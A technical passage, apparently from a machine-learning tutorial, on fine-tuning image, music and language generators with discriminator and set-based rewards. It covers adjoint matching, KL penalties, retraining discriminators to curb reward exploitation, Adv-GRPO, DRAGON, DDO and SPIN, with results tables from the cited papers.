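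Any such algorithm has to deal with the KL penalty, which requires the probability of a finished image. Flow models don't provide reliable values for this, but the penalty becomes easy to calculate if the sampler adds random noise at every step. The developer then compares whole paths from noise to image. If the noise at time t has strength σ(t), the KL divergence between the new generator's paths and the base generator's is the average of

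½ ∫₀¹ ‖u‖² dt, where u = 2(v − v_base)/σ(t)

This charges the generator for every departure from its old velocity v_base.

Penalizing changes to paths has a side effect. Fine-tuning changes the steps but not the starting noise, which may largely determine the image. Suppose hands are well formed in 90% of the data but in only 60% of generated images, because half of the starting points give well-formed hands 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time. Fine-tuning with the ideal reward and λ = 1 raises these rates to 98% and 72%, for an average of 85%, which is still below the 90% in the data. If the starting noise determined the image completely, as it does when the steps add no noise, the optimum would leave the generator unchanged.

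Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias by choosing the noise so that the finished image no longer depends on the starting point. For the flow models described earlier, the schedule is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t)

The noise schedule is infinite at the start, which erases the starting noise, and falls to zero at the end, which keeps the finished image clean. The optimum over paths then produces images with exactly the distribution p∗. This is provably the only schedule that lets the developer switch to any other sampler after training, including the usual one without added noise.

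With that in place, each round of training has four steps:

1. Generate images with the current generator and the added noise, and store every intermediate stage.
2. At each finished image, calculate the slope of the reward and multiply it by λ. This gives the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the reward fastest.
3. Carry the slope back through the stored stages. At each time t, this gives a direction g_t in which to nudge the unfinished image.
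4. Train the network to predict v_base(x, t) + ((1 − t)/t) · g_t at the stored points.

The last step is ordinary regression, as in the generator's initial training. Where the reward is flat, g_t is zero, so the target is the old velocity.

Step 3 saves computation by carrying the slope back through the base generator instead of the current one. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the result is generally not the true gradient along the path, but that this shortcut leaves the optimum unchanged.

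Infinite noise at the start also makes the paths hard to simulate. With the standard numerical method, the unfinished images grew far too large in the first few steps. Beltran-Velez and colleagues wrote a method that exactly solves the part of the equation that causes this problem and holds the network's velocity constant within each step. For JiT, the generator that was hardest to train, the standard method with 50 steps barely increased the reward, while their method did as well with 50 steps as with 100. If the reward doesn't rise, the simulation may therefore be at fault, and it is worth checking before the discriminator.

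### Results on four ImageNet generators

Beltran-Velez and colleagues fine-tuned four generators that produce an image of a requested ImageNet class: SiT, which works in a compressed image format; JiT, which works directly on pixels; and REPA and RAE, both described earlier. The discriminator trained for up to 10,000 steps and the generator for 3,000, compared with a million or more in the original training. Fine-tuning used about 346,000 generated images, roughly a quarter of the number in ImageNet. For each value of λ, fine-tuning took around 500 GPU-hours for JiT and 420 for RAE, more than twice as many as for REPA or SiT.

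The table shows Fréchet distances before and after fine-tuning, with λ chosen to give the lowest distance in each case. DINOv3 is a useful check because the discriminator used DINOv2. For the rows with guidance, the guidance strength was also tuned, both before and after fine-tuning.

| Generator | Guidance | FID before | FID after | DINOv3 distance before | DINOv3 distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
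| SiT | No | 9.38 | 2.62 | 88.2 | 19.3 |
| SiT | Yes | 1.50 | 1.78 | 21.6 | 16.4 |
| REPA | No | 6.48 | 2.14 | 63.9 | 15.6 |
| REPA | Yes | 1.21 | 1.50 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| JiT | No | 7.16 | 2.73 | 33.9 | 11.3 |
| JiT | Yes | 1.91 | 1.87 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| RAE | No | 1.31 | 1.29 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| RAE | Yes | 1.28 | 1.19 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Without guidance, the distance fell in all 16 combinations of four generators and four feature spaces with a tuned λ (15 with λ = 1). Of those 16 decreases, RAE's in FID is doubtful because it was only 0.02 and RAE's distance to held-out ImageNet photographs rose slightly. The other decreases are mostly large and also appear on measures not used to choose λ.

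The two best-known results for SiT come from different fine-tuned models. The model with λ = 1 reached an FID of 2.62, and the model with λ = 20 reached a DINOv3 distance of 19.3. At λ = 1 the DINOv3 distance was 43.8, about half the original, so a developer should not expect a single model to match both results.

With guidance, 14 of the 16 combinations improved, but by less. The DINOv3 distance fell by 12% to 30%, compared with 33% to 78% without guidance, and FID rose for SiT and REPA. Guidance alone had already reduced SiT's DINOv3 distance to 21.6, close to what fine-tuning achieved without guidance. Most users sample with guidance, so the smaller gains apply to them. Fine-tuning without guidance is still useful where generation speed matters, because guidance normally requires a second network evaluation at each step.

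Part of the trouble with guidance is that it exaggerates the correction learned in fine-tuning. Guidance runs the network with and without the requested class and exaggerates the difference between the two velocities. Adjoint matching trained the network only with the class, so after fine-tuning that difference includes the correction. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried using guidance during training, but this often made training unstable.

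### Why the best λ is above 1

With an exact reward and perfect training, λ = 1 would reproduce the data, and any larger value would overshoot. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features was lowest when λ was about 5 to 10, then rose. Coverage dropped at 20, and at 40 the generator collapsed onto images that exploited the discriminator.

The Fréchet distance measures closeness to the data, so a lower distance at λ = 10 means that the generator at λ = 1 was still short of matching the data. It does not mean that the data are a poor target or that the generator should go beyond them, since a model that had done so would score worse.

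Beltran-Velez and colleagues say only that larger values of λ often make reinforcement learning work better in practice, but there are several possible reasons for this. Training at λ = 1 may be unfinished after 3,000 steps, and a larger λ sets a more distant target, which leaves the generator closer to the data when training stops. To keep training stable, they also ignored roughly the largest tenth of the errors at each update (a quarter for RAE), which may remove some of the strongest corrections. The discriminator's logits may also be too small, since a linear head on limited features cannot express the full density ratio, and the R1 penalty used in the sweep may have flattened them further. If much longer training at λ = 1 reduced the distance to the level reached at λ = 10, slow training would be the main cause.

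No single λ suits every feature. FID was generally better at smaller values, and for SiT and REPA it was best at λ = 1. JiT did best at λ = 20 in three of the four feature spaces. An imperfect reward can overshoot on some properties while still being too weak on others, and λ scales all of them together.

Raising λ improved SiT's precision and coverage but lowered its recall. Precision, the share of generated images that fall near real ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.56 at λ = 1 and 0.73 at λ = 10 in DINOv2 features. Coverage, here the share of real images with a generated image nearby, rose from 0.45 to 0.66 and then 0.78. Recall, another estimate of variety, fell from 0.62 to 0.61 and then 0.51. Part of that fall may be harmless, because recall can be misleadingly high for a bad generator, whose isolated malformed images make its range look wider than it is. The rest would be an early sign of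 the loss of variety that becomes obvious at λ = 20.

The objective allows this narrowing. Fine-tuning minimises KL(p ‖ p∗), an average over the generator's own images. An image that the generator never makes adds nothing to that average, so the penalty for dropping a rare kind of image is weak. A large λ also concentrates p∗ on the highest-scoring images, which further weakens the penalty for dropping the others.

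The effect of training with too large a λ can be partly undone without retraining by using a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned generators' velocities. For models trained at λ = 40, this average usually beat both generators but generally did worse than ordinary guidance.

### Preference scores and later preference training

Fine-tuning at λ = 10 also raised the scores from four preference models that it had not used: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic predictor. Each model scored 50,000 images per generator. Without guidance, the average ImageReward score rose from −1.25 to −0.49 for SiT, but only from −0.93 to −0.76 for RAE. With guidance, it rose from −0.58 to −0.31 for SiT and from −0.58 to −0.49 for RAE. Fine-tuned SiT without guidance therefore scored higher than the original SiT with guidance.

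Without guidance, RAE, which started closest to the data, gained the least in all four preference scores. This fits the idea that the gains come from corrected errors. But the prompts were only "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so a higher score may mainly reflect a more recognisable animal or vehicle. The scores also kept rising up to λ = 20, where coverage had already dropped. A preference model scores one image at a time, so it cannot detect a loss of variety across images.

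Beltran-Velez and colleagues then asked whether the discriminator reward makes later preference training easier. They fine-tuned both the original generators and the versions already corrected at λ = 10, using ImageReward as the reward at strengths of 1, 10 and 40. The KL penalty used each version's own starting point as its reference. They evaluated the results by comparing HPSv2, which neither stage had used, with five simple image statistics (brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness).

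Weak preference training of the original generators left visible faults, such as a dog with a malformed face and a bus with a distorted body. Stronger training fixed some of these faults but made the images brighter and whiter. The corrected generators reached higher HPSv2 scores for a similar change in the statistics, and the shapes and colours in their samples looked natural at all three training strengths. The same held in nearly every comparison with other preference scores and with guidance.

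This supports training in two stages, first with the discriminator to correct flaws that the training data can reveal, then with a preference reward for taste. The corrected generators received 3,000 more steps of fine-tuning in total, but extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because preference training from the original generators was already close to its limit after 3,000 of its 5,000 steps. It is less clear whether people would agree with HPSv2. HPSv2 and ImageReward both learned from human comparisons of generated images, so they may share blind spots that five colour statistics would not reveal.

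## Keeping the generator from exploiting the reward

The discriminator learns from the positives and the base generator's samples, so its scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble one or the other. Fine-tuning changes what the generator makes, and some of the new outputs may be of a kind too rare in both sets for the discriminator to have learned to score them accurately. If it overrates them, fine-tuning makes them more common, because it trains the generator to produce whatever scores highly.

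### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose one in 10,000 of the base generator's images has a rainbow texture that no photograph has. A discriminator trained on 10,000 generated images will have seen about one example, which is too few to learn from. If the texture's features resemble those of vivid photographs, the discriminator might assign it a logit of 3, compared with about 0 for ordinary images. The formula for the optimum, p_base · exp(λr), then implies that the texture appears in 0.2% of images at λ = 1, 4% at λ = 2, 45% at λ = 3 and 99.7% at λ = 5. A developer who had tried only λ = 1 and λ = 2 would have little warning of this increase.

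The size of the KL penalty explains the sudden change. A generator that makes only textured images has a KL divergence of log(10,000) = 9.2 from the base generator, and the objective divides this by λ. At λ = 1, the penalty of 9.2 outweighs an extra reward of 3. At λ = 5, the penalty is only 1.8, so the reward outweighs it. A texture's rarity gives little protection, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of rarity. For a texture found in one image in a million, the divergence would be 13.8, only 50% higher. The generators that Beltran-Velez and colleagues saw collapse at λ = 40 may have failed in this way.

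Lowering λ prevents the collapse, but it also holds back the corrections the developer wants, because the KL penalty applies whether the model is repairing a hand or adding a texture. Mao and colleagues had this problem with Flow-GRPO, a method that applies GRPO to flow models. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3 to raise its PickScore, the score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human judges found that image quality had got worse. With a KL penalty, the score reached only 21.84, and Mao and colleagues still thought the images looked degraded. They report only one penalty setting, so a different one might have worked better.

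### Retraining the discriminator as the generator changes

The obvious fix is to keep training the discriminator on the generator's latest samples. Once the rainbow texture becomes common, the discriminator trains on thousands of examples of it and learns to give it a low score. The discriminator's ideal logit is now log(q(x)/p(x)), where p is the distribution of the current generator rather than the base model.

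This also changes where fine-tuning ends. At a resting point, the generator must be the optimum for a reward that comes from its own samples:

p(x) ∝ p_base(x) · (q(x)/p(x))^λ

Collecting the powers of p gives

p(x) ∝ q(x)^(λ/(1+λ)) · p_base(x)^(1/(1+λ))

Both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so the generator always stops between the base and the data. Using the earlier examples, the table compares this with a fixed reward, assuming perfect discriminators.

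| Reward strength λ | Well-formed hands, fixed reward (data: 90%) | Well-formed hands, retrained | Outdoor scenes, fixed reward (data: 50%) | Outdoor scenes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 79% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 88% | 97% | 49% |

If the reward is retrained, a large λ brings the generator close to the data without overshooting, whereas a fixed reward does this only when λ is exactly right.

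Retraining the discriminator also helps with group normalisation. In the earlier calculation, the reward was fixed and the generator ended up making 100% well-formed hands. A retrained discriminator starts to score malformed hands higher once the generator makes fewer of them than the data contain, so as long as the reward has the right sign, training pushes the share of well-formed hands back down when it exceeds 90%.

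The resting point can be hard to reach because training can oscillate, which is a simple case of the instability of GAN training. Suppose λ = 2 and the developer trains the generator all the way to its optimum before retraining the discriminator. The share of well-formed hands rises from 60% to 98% in the first round. They are now too common, so the retrained discriminator penalises them, and the share falls to 4% in the second round. In the third, it rises above 99.99%. At λ = 1, the share alternates between 90% and 60% forever.

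Taking smaller steps between discriminator updates avoids this problem. Another solution is to measure the KL penalty from the latest generator instead of the base model. Each round then multiplies the remaining error, on a log scale, by 1 − λ, so the generator converges to the data distribution for any λ between 0 and 2. But the penalty no longer ties the generator to the base model, so only the discriminator keeps outputs realistic.

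### Adv-GRPO

Mao and colleagues call their version of this Adv-GRPO. When the reward model is PickScore, they compare its average scores for the generator's images and for reference images made with Qwen-Image. If the generator's images score higher, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and fine-tune the last two layers of PickScore's image network to distinguish the reference images from the generator's. Otherwise they leave PickScore unchanged.

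The rule makes sense only if the references are better than the generated images, since it would also penalise a generator whose images had actually become better than the references. It compares averages, so it can miss an exploit that affects only a few images. It also may not leave PickScore unchanged very often, because generated images outscored the references throughout training, according to the paper's appendix.

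Adv-GRPO raised PickScore to 22.78, almost as high as Flow-GRPO, and judges preferred its images. Its win rate over Flow-GRPO was 70.0% with PickScore as the reward and 85.3% with a reward for legible text. Both rates are for aesthetics according to the paper's introduction, but the results section gives the 70% for image quality and the 85.3% for aesthetics. The results section is probably right, because the abstract also gives the 70.0% for image quality.

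The 85.3% result shows that a second reward can restrain the first, but it isn't evidence for retraining. The text reward in that experiment is a fixed rule that reads the words in an image and checks them, so there is nothing to retrain. Mao and colleagues added a second reward for similarity to a reference image, measured with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

The number of judgements behind these percentages is also unclear. The main text reports 12,000 judgements by 12 experts across ten comparisons. The appendix describes 100 questions with three answers each, or 300 in total. If those 300 cover all ten comparisons, each win rate comes from about 30 judgements, and a 70% win rate has a margin of error of 16 points.

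Even with retraining, the PickScore version looked worse in image quality than the original Stable Diffusion 3, although judges preferred its aesthetics. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with their DINOv2 head, weighting the whole-image score at 0.7 and the patch scores at 0.3. They updated this head ten times for every update of the generator. Judges preferred the result to the original model on aesthetics (72.4%), quality and fit to the prompt. Against Flow-GRPO with PickScore, it won 93.5% of comparisons on quality. Text accuracy in its images rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure it directly. Presumably the head learned to favor accurate text because some references had well-drawn lettering.

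Mao and colleagues did not test the same DINOv2 head without updates, so it is unclear how much of this came from retraining. The PickScore experiment comes closer to such a test because it compares a frozen reward model with a retrained one. But the retrained model also learned from Qwen-Image's pictures, so its advantage may come from better examples.

### Live accompaniment

A cleaner test comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without knowing the melody's next note. They first used supervised training on pop and folk songs, then reinforcement learning with a reward for chords that fit the melody and penalties for faults such as long silences and repeated chords. Models trained this way learned to play a few safe chords.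 A musician who tried one said it "keeps giving me the same two chords".

Wu and colleagues added −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a chord sequence comes from the training data. The discriminator receives only the chords, not the melody. It penalises repetition, while the task reward still penalises natural-sounding chords that ignore the melody. A discriminator that also received the melody restored less of the variety, perhaps because it memorised melody and chord pairs from the training set.

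Updating the discriminator less often than the generator keeps it from getting too far ahead. If it can tell every generated sequence from a real one with near certainty, all the generated sequences score about equally badly, and the generator has nothing to learn from. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the generator's. After that, it is updated only when its reward, averaged over the last three steps, exceeds 1. The reward is −log(1 − D), which equals 1 at D ≈ 0.63, so the discriminator is updated only when it gives the generator's music more than roughly a 63% chance of being real. In 1,000 steps, it received only 67 updates, 27 of them after the first 200.

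The table shows results on melodies held out from training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a collection contains.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
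| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The two middle rows differ only in the discriminator reward, which restored most of the variety that reinforcement learning had removed. Diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) over three training runs with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) over three without it. The gain in harmony is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, a variant of GRPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

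Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems. They rated the one with the discriminator highest on how well it followed them, how fast it adapted, and how much control they felt. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning, was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. However, ReaLchords was also trained on less data and lacked a term that encourages variety, and the musicians never tried the new system without its discriminator, so their ratings support the system as a whole more than the discriminator itself.

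Wu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not enough for this task, since the version without a discriminator had one and still lost its variety. But their penalty had a weight of only 0.001 (λ = 1,000). The experiment shows that a weak penalty fails, but not whether a stronger one would work.

Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and slightly reduced diversity. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rule-based penalties, the model began writing sequences that broke the format for chords, so simple faults like these are better handled by rules. A discriminator should easily spot such sequences, so perhaps it was updating too rarely to keep up with the model.

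### What retraining costs

Liu and colleagues retrain GAN-RM between rounds of fine-tuning so that it learns to distinguish the latest generator's images from the same 500 positives. The FIDs given earlier for GAN-RM with DPO come from three such rounds.

The first round, before any retraining, brought 69% of the total improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 53% for SDXL, and the other two rounds each brought roughly half of the rest. Liu and colleagues did not test a run that kept the first reward model for all three rounds, so the later gains may come partly from longer training. The fixed set of 500 positive images could also become a problem with more rounds. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to find finer differences using the same images, and memorising them becomes easier by comparison.

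A changing reward is also harder to work with. A higher score at step 800 than at step 400 doesn't mean better images, because the discriminator has changed. Any checks for calibration and shortcuts made before fine-tuning apply only to the first version. The update schedule also needs tuning, and the published schedules differ too widely to give much guidance. Mao and colleagues update their head ten times per generator step, while Wu and colleagues update theirs about once every 15 generator steps.

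A fixed discriminator avoids all of this, and it gave large improvements on ImageNet at moderate values of λ. Retraining the discriminator is most justified when the generator has to move far from its starting point, or when it is also being trained on a task reward that can itself be exploited.

### Scoring sets of outputs

Retraining makes the reward depend on what else the generator produces. A developer can get the same effect by scoring a whole set of outputs with a measure such as the Fréchet distance. To see how this works, suppose an encoder reduces each image to one number. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the real images, and m and s for those of the generated ones. The Fréchet distance is then

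(m − μ)² + (s − σ)²

If we add a few images with feature value z to the generated set, the distance changes in proportion to

2(m − μ)(z − m) + (1 − σ/s) · ((z − m)² − s²)

The first term is negative, and so adds to the reward, for images that move the average towards the data. In the second term, unusual images lower the distance when the generated images vary too little (s < σ) and raise it when they vary too much (s > σ). For example, with μ = m = 0 and σ = 1, an image at z = 2 is rewarded when s = 0.5 and penalized when s = 1.5, whereas a fixed reward would give it the same score in both cases.

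When the means and spreads match, both terms are zero for every image. The distance therefore acts like a constantly retrained discriminator that can only use averages and spreads, so it can miss other differences. For example, if half of a generator's images had a feature value of −1 and the other half had a value of 1, they would perfectly match a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by this measure.

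FID normally requires about 50,000 images and returns one number for all of them, which gives the generator very little information about which images to change. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, make FID practical as a reward by replacing a small part of an image set at a time. They generate a reference set of 5,000 images, swap a random 50 for new images of the same classes, and measure the FID of the result against 5,000 real images. All 50 new images receive the negative of that FID as their reward. Subtracting the batch's average reward then leaves only the difference made by each swap. Every ten steps, they regenerate the reference set with the current generator.

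This reduced the FID of SiT, the ImageNet generator described earlier, from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 steps. When Li and colleagues optimised ImageReward instead, FID rose to 34.26, and the images lost variety and developed rainbow patterns. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first model was trained on FID itself. Li and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero for their own method, and if they did the same for ImageReward, nothing kept that model close to the original generator.

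Other measures suggest the improvement is real. The distance in DINOv2 features, which the reward did not use, fell from 230 to 165. Coverage rose from 0.870 to 0.895, while recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, so most of the variety remained.

Scoring single images may not be the problem, however. Beltran-Velez and colleagues' fixed discriminator also scores images one at a time, and at λ = 1 it cut SiT's FID by 72% without optimising FID, compared with 30% for Li and colleagues. The gap is large, although the numbers are not directly comparable because the starting points and samplers differ. A reward shared by 50 images carries less information about each one, and adjoint matching can also use the slope of the discriminator's score.

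The gains also depended on the sampler. Li and colleagues trained with a sampler that adds noise at each step, and found negligible improvement with the usual sampler, which adds none. They therefore tried a much smaller intervention, in which the reward only chooses the weights for averaging eight saved versions of a generator. This works with the usual sampler, and reduced FID from 3.74 to 3.52 for one ImageNet model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one. The gains are small, but with only eight numbers to adjust, the generator has much less room to exploit the reward.

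### Matching a collection of music

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) trains a text-to-music model with rewards that score sets of outputs. It generates two batches from the same prompts and labels the one closer to a reference collection positive and the other negative. It then goes through the pairs one by one, swapping the two pieces whenever that brings the positive batch closer to the collection. The generator learns to imitate the final positive batch and avoid the negative one. Because the procedure does not need the reward's gradient, it works with almost any measure of a set.

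Bai and colleagues report that, with a suitable reference collection, the model fine-tuned without preference labels won 60.95% of human votes on music quality (their introduction gives 61.2%). That is a modest gain over the 50% expected from chance.

Some of the rewards score each song separately by comparing the spread of short pieces cut from it with the spread of the whole collection. This seems an odd target, since one song shouldn't vary as much as thousands do, and it can't detect whether the generator's songs all sound alike. It still worked well. With features from the generator's own audio compressor, the model fine-tuned on this reward beat the original on the target in 93.9% of comparisons. On a separate model of human ratings, it won 78.3% of comparisons, while a model trained directly on those ratings' model won 85.2%.

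Written descriptions did equally well as the reference on predicted ratings. Bai and colleagues used CLAP, an encoder that places audio and text in the same feature space, to compare generated songs with the captions of their training music. This reward used no recordings and reached 78.3%. The choice of collection mattered a great deal, though. A smaller, less consistent set of recordings that also fitted the training prompts less well reached only 51.3% with the audio compressor's features.

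Generators can also exploit rewards that score whole batches. Training to reduce the distance in the compressor's features succeeded in 70.5% of comparisons, but the distance in CLAP's features improved in only 1%. These percentages exaggerate the effect, because Bai and colleagues compare averages over many overlapping sets of 40 songs, so a small but consistent change can produce a result near 0% or 100%. Even so, the generator clearly moved closer to the collection in the compressor's features and further from it in CLAP's.

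### Charging the generator for what it leaves out

A developer can also change the KL penalty, since the usual one does little to prevent a loss of variety. Reversing the two distributions gives KL(q ‖ p), which averages over real examples and becomes infinite if the generator stops producing something that the data contain. Ordinary language model training already minimises this divergence, and for an image generator the usual matching loss can substitute for it. In practice, the developer mixes some ordinary training on real examples into the reinforcement learning.

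With this charge, the optimum is

p(x) = q(x) / (λ · (c − r(x)))

where c is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now grows much more slowly with the reward than in the exponential formula. Suppose indoor and outdoor scenes are equally common in both the data and the base generator, and a reward model scores outdoor scenes one point higher. At λ = 10, the usual charge leaves 0.005% indoor scenes, while the reversed one leaves 4.8%.

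The reversed charge protects variety but does little to prevent new exploits. If an output absent from the data scored 2, compared with 1 for outdoor scenes and 0 for indoor ones, it would receive 92.5% of the probability at the optimum when λ = 10. The charge is computed only on real examples, so it penalizes such an output only for the probability it takes from them. It therefore works better as an addition to a discriminator or the usual charge than as a replacement.

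### Which safeguard to choose

A fixed discriminator with a KL penalty is the best starting point for a generator with visible faults and plenty of real examples, because it is the simplest option and the developer can inspect the reward before using it. The developer should raise λ gradually and save the generator at each setting, because a harmless error can abruptly become a collapse.

Retraining the reward model is worthwhile if the generator keeps making the same high-scoring mistake while it still has other faults. Retraining once, on samples that include the mistake, is a reasonable first response. Continuous retraining suits harder cases, such as a live accompanist that must also satisfy a separate task reward or a generator that must adopt a new style. Wu and colleagues' schedule, which holds the discriminator back until the generator catches up, is a good starting point for continuous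 retraining.

A set-based reward makes most sense when the main problem is that outputs are too alike. It is easiest to use when outputs fall into known classes, because a balanced set is then simple to build. Li and colleagues have tested theirs only on ImageNet classes and leave open how to build such a set for free-form prompts. The developer should measure the distance with an encoder that the reward does not use, and stop training when that distance begins to rise.

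## Using real data without a separate reward model

A separate discriminator is one more network to train, check and sometimes retrain. If the generator can compute how probable an output is, a developer can use the generator as the discriminator. A single loss then replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. However, the resulting reward isn't built on a pretrained encoder and may depend too much on surface details.

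### The generator as its own discriminator

An ideal discriminator has the logit log(q(x)/p_base(x)). Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, replace the unknown q with the model being trained, p, and define the logit as

r(x) = log(p(x)/p_base(x))

where p_base is now a frozen copy of the model. Putting this into the usual logistic loss for a discriminator gives

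L = −E_q[log σ(r(x))] − E_base[log(1 − σ(r(x)))]

The first average is over real examples and the second is over samples from the frozen copy. This loss is smallest when the logit equals log(q/p_base), and since the logit is log(p/p_base), p must equal q. A sufficiently flexible model therefore matches the data distribution, as it would after reinforcement learning on an ideal logit at λ = 1. DPO uses the same substitution for human preferences.

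D stands for σ(r). Training raises the log-probability of each real example with strength 1 − D and lowers that of each generated example with strength D. The table shows one update, partway through training, for two answers to the same prompt. The log-probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the update changes them directly instead of through the network's weights.

| | Real answer | Generated answer |
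|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the frozen copy | −42.0 | −30.0 |
| Log-probability under the model | −41.0 | −30.5 |
| Logit r | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Change | +0.27 | −0.38 |
| New log-probability under the model | −40.73 | −30.88 |

The loss for the two answers falls from 0.79 to 0.60. The real answer is now 3.6 times as likely as under the frozen copy, but the generated answer is still about 19,000 times as likely as the real one. The reward measures how much the model has changed an answer's probability since the copy was frozen, which can be very different from how often the model produces a good answer.

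At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so D is one half for every example. Pushing down the probability of all the model's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem about a linear loss. The first step is therefore, on average, an ordinary supervised step of half the size. Any advantage over supervised training must come from later steps, when D differs between examples, or from approximations in computing the model's probabilities.

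### Self-play with demonstrations

For language models, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had already used the same logit in SPIN. With the demonstration y as the winner and the model's own answer y′ as the loser, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−β · [r(y) − r(y′)]))

with β = 1/λ. After each round, the trained model replaces the frozen copy and writes a new set of losing answers.

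This loss depends only on the difference between the two logits. In the worked example, lowering both of the model's original log-probabilities by 3 would leave this loss unchanged, whereas the loss with separate terms would rise from 0.79 to 2.16. SPIN can therefore lower its loss while making the demonstrations less likely.

The process has a resting point where the model matches the demonstrations. There, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so a logit difference of z is exactly as common as one of −z. The average of log(1 + e^(−βz)) and log(1 + e^(βz)) is smallest at z = 0, so the model can't lower the loss by moving. Away from that point, Zixiang Chen and colleagues show that a round trained to its optimum gives

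p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · (q(x)/p_old(x))^(1/β)

This is the geometric mixture from the fixed-reward case, with λ = 1/β. The first three rounds used β = 0.1, so λ = 10. At the optimum, each of these rounds would overshoot the data by nine times the original error on a log scale. This presumably didn't happen because each round made only two passes over the data at a low learning rate.

The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B already trained with supervision on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. SPIN reused 50,000 prompts and answers from that set. The table gives the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

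| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 58.14 |
| One more pass of supervised training | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 4, followed by DPO | 64.05 |

SPIN improved the model, while more supervised training on the same data made it worse. Most of the gain came from two tests. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 27% to 39%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 44 to 55. The general knowledge score fell by about one point. The four rounds took about 36 hours in total on eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate answers.

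Zixiang Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as the model approaching a limit, and they accept that a fixed set of demonstrations caps what SPIN can achieve. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised β to 5 for the last one. Both changes could have made the later gains smaller, so the levelling off is weak evidence that the model had nearly matched the demonstrations.

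The SPIN paper calls the demonstrations human-annotated, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat conversations. The demonstrations therefore came from a stronger model, which makes it easier to satisfy the condition that they be better than the generator's outputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Just Say What You Want* that SPIN always treats the model's current answer as worse than the demonstration, which may not be true. The objection grows stronger with each successful round, since more of the model's answers will be better than the demonstrations.

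*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025) also replaces preference labels and a reward model with a discriminative loss on the language model. It reports that this method compares well with both supervised training and preference optimisation. Like SPIN's results, this suggests that supervised training does not use all the information in the demonstrations.

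### Direct Discriminative Optimization on images

Zheng and colleagues applied their loss, DDO, to two kinds of image generator. VAR generates an image as a sequence of tokens, so it can compute log p(x) exactly. EDM and EDM2 are diffusion models, which can't do this without a lot of computation. For these, DDO compares how accurately the model and the frozen copy remove noise from x, as Diffusion-DPO does.

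An image's log-probability can run into the thousands, where the sigmoid is so flat that the examples have almost no influence on training. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the logit by a small number β and give the generated examples their own weight α. For a suitable α, the optimum is again the geometric mixture with λ = 1/β. They used β = 0.02 for VAR, so the nominal target is λ = 50, far beyond the data. They point out that guidance exaggerates differences similarly.

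The table gives FID before and after training. For VAR, both columns leave out the usual sampling tricks, which discard unlikely tokens.

| Generator | Dataset | Guidance | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | CIFAR-10, by class | No | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S | ImageNet, 64 pixels | No | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L | ImageNet, 512 pixels | No | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d16 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | No | 11.33 | 3.12 |
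| VAR-d16 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | Yes | 3.71 | 2.54 |
| VAR-d30 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | No | 4.74 | 1.79 |
| VAR-d30 | ImageNet, 256 pixels | Yes | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The sampling tricks alone bring the original VAR-d16 from 11.33 down to 3.62, which makes DDO's drop to 3.12 less impressive. DDO seems to have taught the model to avoid unlikely tokens without those tricks, and to have improved it somewhat further. Fine-tuning reduced the diffusion models' FID by 30% to 40%, while continuing EDM's ordinary training brought no improvement.

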